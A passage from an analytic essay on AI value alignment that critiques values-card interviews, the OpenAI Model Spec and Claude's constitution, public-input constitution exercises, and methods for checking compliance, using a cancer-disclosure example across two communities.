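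These are good results for a process meant to win public acceptance, but they don't show that the cards are accurate. People may like a card because they have just spent 15 minutes answering questions about their lives. Researchers could test this by giving some participants another person's card and asking whether it expressed what they cared about. Participants can also accept a value's position as fair without agreeing with it.

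### Does the interviewer shape the answers?

Klingefjord and colleagues publish a transcript that gives some reason to worry. A participant begins by saying that abortion is murder and that the girl should do what Jesus would want. The interviewer asks her several questions about her own life, then offers a card called "Religious Adherence", under which ChatGPT should help users follow their religious beliefs. The card lists feelings of loyalty and blessing, neither of which she has mentioned.

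She accepts the card for Christians only, since encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist to follow their faith would violate her own. The interviewer assures her that the card wouldn't guide conversations with all users, even though the study was meant to build a shared guide for ChatGPT. She now says no, because she can't encourage anyone to follow what she considers a false religion. The interviewer then asks whether the card is right for her own conversations with ChatGPT, and she answers, "Yes but only with fellow Christians." The interviewer thanks her and ends the interview without offering a revised card.

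Klingefjord and colleagues present her case as a success because the process moved her from a slogan to something more personal. They also found that people whose first answers sounded ideological felt as well represented as everyone else. But the card leaves out her claim that abortion is wrong and the restriction to Christians that she kept asking for. Some of the agreement in the graph may come from leaving out what people disagree about. This is one interview out of about 500, so we can't tell from it how often that happened.

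The stories could have a larger effect than the interviews. Klingefjord and colleagues designed them to make each move look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. GPT-4 also chose the direction of each move. The finished graph contained only one small cycle (arrows that lead back to their starting point), which suggests that people's judgements were coherent. But the graph would also have few cycles if GPT-4 had consistent opinions about wisdom and participants agreed with any good story.

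The number of judgements is also small. 500 people read three stories each, so there were at most 1,500 judgements, or an average of 15 per arrow, and fewer if some were about pairs that failed. If people had answered yes or no at random, about half the proposed arrows would have passed.

A good test would be to reverse the stories for half the participants. They could read about someone whose passion for astronomy faded until she learned to study it every evening. If most of them also thought she had become wiser, the arrow from discipline to curiosity would reflect the story more than the values.

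The case study also leaves the method's reliability uncertain, because Klingefjord and colleagues did not interview the same people twice or compare GPT-4 with another model or a human interviewer. A researcher could do both and count how often a person gets the same card, though some matches would occur by chance. For example, in the 60 interviews with women who had had or considered an abortion, 22% produced the card "Informed Autonomy", so two of these women picked at random would both have it about 5% of the time.

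All the participants were American, and Klingefjord and colleagues say it remains to be seen how well the process works in countries such as Nigeria, China and the United Arab Emirates. Translating the interview might not be enough. It asks what a person attends to when choosing, which suits people who think of values as personal criteria. A son who considers obedience part of being a son may have little to say about how he weighs his father's wishes, because he doesn't think it is up to him to weigh them.

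### Do the cards carry over?

Klingefjord and colleagues tested whether cards apply beyond the question that produced them. They showed participants a mix of cards from all three questions and asked which would be wise to use for the question each participant had chosen. Participants picked 38.2% of the cards from their own question and 38.3% of those from the other two.

Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the cards generalise. But they also view values as highly contextual, which suggests that cards about abortion should suit the abortion question better than cards about homework do. The cards may be general enough to sound sensible almost anywhere. Participants also saw only cards that resembled their own, so the least suitable ones from other questions had probably been filtered out.

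Picking a card is also different from acting on it. In a demonstration consisting of a single conversation, one of the researchers asked GPT-4 about a child who refuses to take Ritalin, and the model used cards from the study to answer. Klingefjord and colleagues left training a model on the graph for later and didn't know whether users would prefer the result. In December 2025, Edelman and colleagues still listed as an open question whether values in this form can reliably guide a model in ways users would endorse.

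Using a graph also requires deciding which context a new conversation belongs to, which Klingefjord and colleagues leave to a language model. If the model labels the exam request "when a student wants to learn", one card wins, but if it chooses "when someone is under pressure", another might. The graph makes the label visible, so a critic can object to it, but choosing the label still takes judgement. For the chatbot that imitates a dead father, the nearest label might be "when someone is grieving" or "when someone wants to honour a parent", and the graph doesn't show which is closer. Klingefjord and colleagues expect the graph to do poorly in situations very unlike any that people have faced.

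### Values as text: the Model Spec and Claude's constitution

The largest developers rely on text, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation.

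The Spec still has a good deal of structure. A chain of command settles whose instructions count. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most rules are defaults that users and developers can change. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) finds the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, so the move towards judgement shouldn't be exaggerated.

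Suppose the daughter's earlier chats show that she phones her mother every Sunday. A new subsection on context allows the model to treat such history as evidence of what she wants. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), care includes following relevant social norms, but the model has to work out whether those are the norms of her parents' village or of the city where she lives. A more definite passage, which Mowshowitz quotes, allows the model to raise something she could later regret, as it might with someone about to send an angry email, but forbids it to treat its prediction of what she would eventually decide as her decision. So the model can mention her mother but can't quietly plan on the daughter staying.

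Anthropic's constitution for Claude leaves even more to judgement. *Claude's Constitution* describes the document as the final authority on Anthropic's vision for Claude, and Anthropic wants all its other guidance and training to be consistent with it. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) stresses that the document explains the reasons behind Anthropic's intentions. Anthropic accepts that no document can anticipate every value that comes up across millions of conversations, and aims for "good judgment and sound values that can be applied contextually". An article excerpted in the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* describes the constitution as mostly broad standards rather than clear-cut rules. For example, "drive carefully" is a standard, while "drive below 50" is a rule. A standard applies even in situations its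 writers didn't foresee, but people will disagree about what it requires.

Edelman and colleagues cite the Model Spec as an example of values written as text with no internal structure. That description is too harsh, because the Spec's chain of command is a form of structure, and it is also a poor fit for a constitution that explains its reasons. But a chain of command ranks the people giving instructions, and doesn't rank honesty against care when one user wants both. Mowshowitz points out that the Spec's five values often conflict, and complains that many of the new examples have such obvious answers that readers can't learn from them what to do in hard cases.

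### Does a written value mean the same to every reader?

Honesty is a good test case. In one of the constitution's examples, a user asks whether they could have done anything to prevent their pet's death, when they could have. *Thoughts on Claude’s Constitution* objects that the recommended answer leaves out part of the truth. That may be fine if the owner is asking whether to blame themselves, but not if they want to know whether the vet failed them. The critic and Anthropic both value honesty and are reading the same text, yet they disagree about whether the answer clearly avoids deception. A critique in Lawfare makes the broader point that transparency is not the same as conceptual clarity.

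Disagreement like this is easy to miss in an average. Suppose two readers agree on 98% of easy cases and 55% of hard ones, and 90% of cases are easy. Their overall agreement is 0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 55% = 93.7%, which looks high, but on yes-or-no questions 55% is little better than chance. Developers should therefore report agreement on hard cases separately.

Language may add to the problem. Anthropic expects Claude to reason with human concepts because Claude learned from human text, and those concepts may differ between languages. Anthropic also found that Claude was warmer in Hindi and Arabic conversations, which could be a sensible adjustment to its users or a different reading of the same constitution. Asking bilingual users to judge pairs of replies to the same request would help distinguish these explanations.

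A model may understand a value perfectly and still not act on it. OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledge that their models don't always behave as the documents describe. If Claude gives the pet's owner a misleading answer, the answer alone doesn't show whether Claude misunderstood "honesty" or training failed to make it honest.

Values cards are text too, so they need interpretation. A chatbot following the curiosity card can't see a user's eyes light up, so it has to decide what counts as the equivalent in a typed message. Researchers could measure whether cards are clearer than principles. They could give readers in several countries the same hard cases along with a bare principle, a principle with its reasons, or a values card, and then see which group's members agree most with each other about what the model should do. To test whether the values carry over, researchers should take the cases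 from situations that weren't used to write any of the three.

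## Can negotiation and revision replace a fixed measure of values?

Some critics of value measurement want the people an AI system affects to decide together what a written value, such as honesty or respect, requires of it when they disagree. Those people could revisit their decision when a new case comes up. Values would no longer be treated as a fixed target that researchers find and developers then aim at.

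Suppose a hospital group offers the same medical advice assistant in two communities. In the first, almost everyone thinks patients should hear bad news about their health before anyone else does. In the second, families expect the doctor to tell a close relative, who decides how much the patient should know and when. A woman in the second community uploads a scan report that shows advanced cancer and asks the assistant what it means. Both communities might rate the importance of honesty at 5 out of 6, so the developers couldn't work out from the ratings how the assistant should answer her.

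### Standards for a social role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want people to negotiate standards for each system's social role. Self-driving cars should follow the rules of the road, for example, and a general-purpose assistant should live up to the ideal of a good assistant. They think society has to decide what that ideal includes, but they suggest that a good assistant wouldn't assume people want the same thing in one context as in another. It would help people understand hard choices without pretending to know which option is best. It would let their values change but wouldn't manipulate them, and it may refuse to harm others on their behalf.

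Everyone with a stake in the system would help set its standards, which should be ones that nobody could reasonably reject. Patients, relatives and doctors from both communities might agree that before discussing any result, the assistant must ask patients how much they want to know and who else should hear it. The assistant would then ask the woman with the scan these questions before mentioning cancer.

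People can accept such a rule for different reasons, some because it respects the patient's independence and others because it gives the family a role. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect people to agree on norms far more easily than on a single scale for ranking all outcomes. That seems right here, but the rule doesn't cover the hardest case, where the woman wants to know everything and her son begs the assistant not to tell her.

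If negotiation fails or takes too long, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would let developers use norms that people would hypothetically agree on. This is easier than negotiating, but the developers are guessing what other people would say, and should check their guesses against some real negotiations. Groups can also run separate systems if those systems hardly affect anyone else. The hospital could give each community its own assistant, though that wouldn't settle a dispute between a mother and son in the same house.

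### Recording the rater's situation

Arzberger and colleagues, whose idea of situated values the critics partly rely on, make three proposals that would change how developers collect and use ratings. In *situated annotation*, raters record their situation, values and reasons along with their choice, and users do the same after release. Raters from the second community might say whether they imagined being the patient or her son. If people want openness as patients but discretion as relatives, the difference would appear as disagreement or noise in an ordinary rating task.

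*Expressive instruction* means training a model in a way that preserves these differences, for example with separate reward functions for honesty and for sparing distress. Arzberger and colleagues also want developers to be able to inspect what each function has learned. In *reflexive adaptation*, the system responds to the user's changing situation. It can personalise its answers, for example by giving every detail to a woman who wants it, or follow an *overlapping consensus*, Rawls's term for principles that people with different moral views accept.

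Arzberger and colleagues warn that personalisation can trap people in echo chambers, and that the search for consensus can stall or favour those who already have power. They offer their proposals as research directions and have not built a system that uses them. Situated annotation would be the easiest proposal to test. In the studies they cite, raters agreed only 63–77% of the time. If raters who reported similar situations agreed more often, information about those situations would be worth collecting.

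### Working out values during use

Users could also decide what matters while they use the system. In *Co-Constructing Alignment*, Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026) explored how people might want to do this. They recruited 12 people from several disciplines through personal academic networks and asked them to keep diaries of times when a chatbot's answer to a research task didn't fit the situation. In four workshops of about three hours each, the participants discussed which values had been at risk, chose images to express how they wanted to deal with the model, and sketched controls for doing so.

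Many of the diary entries concerned plain errors, such as invented sources or code fixes that didn't work. Others involved values. One participant asked for advice on handling distress in a study, and ChatGPT criticised the design for not involving people in the middle of a mental health crisis. Most participants who tried to correct the model reworded their prompts, but some had no interest in learning how to prompt better.

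Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues used the workshops to derive four roles for users. A *calibrator* adjusts the model's behaviour, a *sensemaker* tries to understand how it interprets things, a *boundary setter* decides when not to use it, and a *community steward* helps develop shared norms. Participants sketched sliders for competing values and a map showing which countries an answer drew on. The woman with the scan could act as a boundary setter by telling the assistant to leave all results to her doctor.

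Some users in the study thought of controls beyond rewriting a prompt. Nobody built these controls, and participants often struggled to connect an incident to a value and then to a design, so the study doesn't show that the controls would work. Invented sources don't require negotiation, because hardly anyone wants them.

Patients may also be too ill or frightened to negotiate. Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues think participation should be optional, and they insist that developers remain responsible for harm. They also think participation is most useful when the stakes are high, but a woman who has just read about her own tumour may have little energy to adjust sliders. Another risk is that the assistant influences the values it helps a user work out, as the chatbots in Rahman and colleagues' experiment temporarily did.

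### What developers' public-input exercises have shown

Developers have tried asking the public to help set standards. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 1,002 US adults, representative by age, gender, income and region, proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on one another's proposals. The researchers had screened out people who knew nothing about generative AI. They removed duplicates and unusable statements, then chose among the remaining 275 by *group-aware consensus*. They sorted participants into two groups by how they voted and scored each statement by multiplying the share of one group that agreed with it by the share of the other.

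*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this process is a kind of majority rule, but the formula gives minorities more weight than a simple majority vote would. Suppose the larger group has two thirds of the participants, and a statement is supported by 98% of that group and 50% of the smaller one. Overall support is 82%, but the statement would fail because its score is only 0.98 × 0.50 = 0.49, below the cutoff of 0.723.

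Smaller minorities have less protection. If people who want relatives to hear bad news first make up a tenth of one group, and everyone else in both groups wants patients to hear it first, the majority's rule scores 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and passes easily. The researchers also chose the cutoff so that the public constitution would contain 95 ideas, the same number as Anthropic's own.

About half the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped, but the public one put more weight on impartiality and on accessibility for disabled people. Huang and colleagues trained two otherwise identical models, one on each constitution. The model trained on the public constitution was less biased on all nine social dimensions of a benchmark and about equally good at language and mathematics. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence, while the other model refused to answer. These differences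 suggest that public input changed the model's behaviour. But Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether the model followed its principles, and they left it to resolve conflicts between those principles.

In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries, all of whom could read English, ranked four answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explained their choices. A reasoning model ranked the same answers according to OpenAI's Model Spec, and its rankings matched the participants' about 80% of the time. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories. OpenAI proposed changes to the Spec based on some of these disagreements, then adopted some of the changes, postponed some and rejected others.

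The 80% is hard to interpret. If it refers to the order of pairs of answers, chance would give 50%. OpenAI acknowledges that the ranking model had learned from data on human preferences, so its rankings might have matched the participants' regardless of the Spec. Running the model again without the Spec would show how much the text contributed. OpenAI also did not ask the participants whether the final proposals captured what they meant.

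OpenAI focused on preferences that participants shared. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2026) found substantial variation in preferences among 15,000 people in five countries, so any one default may leave many people unhappy. OpenAI has since released CoVal, a dataset of participants' own criteria for good answers, to help identify the values behind such disagreements.

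Both exercises were consultations rather than negotiations, because the company or its researchers decided what to do with the answers. According to *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026), few current alignment techniques allow meaningful public participation. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Spec as an evolving document with a process for changing individual parts, but participants can't force OpenAI to reopen a question.

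### How to tell whether a system keeps to an agreement

Once people have agreed on a standard, they need to check whether the system follows it. If the hospital's assistant must ask patients how much they want to know, someone has to define what counts as asking, collect conversations, and judge them consistently. These steps operationalise the standard and raise the usual questions about reliability and validity.

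Some agreements are too vague to check. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), AI agents representing simulated people wrote policies on swarms of AI agents. They reached agreement at the earliest possible round in all 1,000 deliberations. When the agents had to divide a fixed budget among four priorities, outcomes varied more and the risk of leaving someone dissatisfied was greater. Simulated people may be easier to please than real ones, but the result suggests that negotiators should work through conflicts such as the one between the mother and son before they announce an agreement about "honesty".

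Researchers can test compliance with written standards at scale. *SpecEval* (2025) used one language model to write test prompts for each statement in a developer's published standards, and another to judge the answers. The best model it tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 84% on Anthropic's constitution. But the score depends on the judge. Suppose the hospital's assistant breaks the agreed rule in 5% of conversations in both communities, and a judging model catches 80% of these violations. In the first community's language it also wrongly flags 10% of the good conversations, and in the second's it wrongly flags 20%:

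first community: 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 13.5% flagged

second community: 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 23% flagged

The assistant seems to break the agreement far more often in the second community, although its behaviour is equally good in both. This is the problem of measurement invariance again. If people from each community check a sample of the conversations, researchers can estimate the judge's errors and correct for them:

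true rate = (share flagged − false-flag rate) / (catch rate − false-flag rate)

For the second community, this gives (0.23 − 0.20) / (0.80 − 0.20) = 5%.

Supporters of negotiation can accept all this. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues treat people's ratings as evidence about a standard rather than as the target itself. Measuring compliance is also easier than measuring a community's values, because the measure only has to work for one rule in one kind of conversation, until people revise the rule. When they do, researchers should score a sample of old conversations under the new rule to tell whether a change in the score came from the assistant or the rule.

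Measurement can also show what to renegotiate. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) describes scenarios that force models to trade one value against another. It links cases of strong disagreement among the models to problems in OpenAI's Model Spec. If different models given the same rule handle the woman's question in opposite ways, the negotiators probably need to clarify the rule.

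### Who gets heard

Negotiation can favour people with time, confidence and organisation. A patients' association can send someone to every meeting about a hospital's AI assistant, while a man caring for his dying wife can't. *The urban right to AI* (2026), which reviews eight participatory projects, concludes that participation takes resources and capacity.

AI agents that represent people in negotiations could save them time, but Anthis and colleagues found that they can also create new inequalities. In 5,947 deliberations about budgets, simulated people got results closer to their wishes if they told their agents to write longer messages, cooperate less or state preferences in numbers. Agents that spoke later also had more influence, as did those running on Claude Opus 5. With so many deliberations, even small effects would be statistically significant, so these results don't mean that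 agents who write longer messages usually get their way. When 746 real people tried the process, most preferred to take part themselves, though they preferred having an agent to giving their views to a single AI model that decided alone.

Summaries are another weak point. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites evidence that language models underrepresent minority views when they summarise public contributions, and that the order of the contributions affects the summary.

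Organisers can partly remedy unequal participation by choosing participants at random, as pollsters do, and paying them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the people a system could harm most, who often know most about the harm. For the assistant, that could mean seriously ill patients. Ordinary rating tasks also silence minorities, and give them no chance to object. Supporters of negotiation can add that even a perfect measure of values wouldn't give patients a say. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) similarly distinguishes alignment from legitimacy, which depends on whether the public recognises the power held over it as justified.

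### When local practice is unjust

The most serious objection to local standards is that they can preserve injustice. Suppose that in the second community, sons usually hear their mothers' diagnoses before the mothers do, while men are the first to hear their own. An assistant that adapts to local practice would help keep women out of decisions about their own treatment. Asking the women might not reveal the problem, because people often learn to accept what they can't change.

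Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recognise that many social norms are oppressive. They answer that each person must be able to accept a standard on reasonable grounds, and a woman could reasonably reject a rule that hides her illness from her because she is a woman. The overlapping consensus that Arzberger and colleagues describe could also rule out this practice. But someone has to judge which objections are reasonable, and people who defend the practice will dispute that judgement. This approach therefore requires some standards that a local majority can't overturn, such as a patient's right to a truthful answer when she asks for one. People could still revise those standards, but through a wider process than a meeting in one community.

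Such a right would still allow for local custom. A woman could ask the assistant to talk to her son, as long as it asks her in private and she can change her mind. The hospital should also compare how often the assistant gives men and women their results, and how often each group asks for them. A large gap would give the community a reason to reopen the question, though it wouldn't prove injustice, since some women may prefer to leave the matter to their families.
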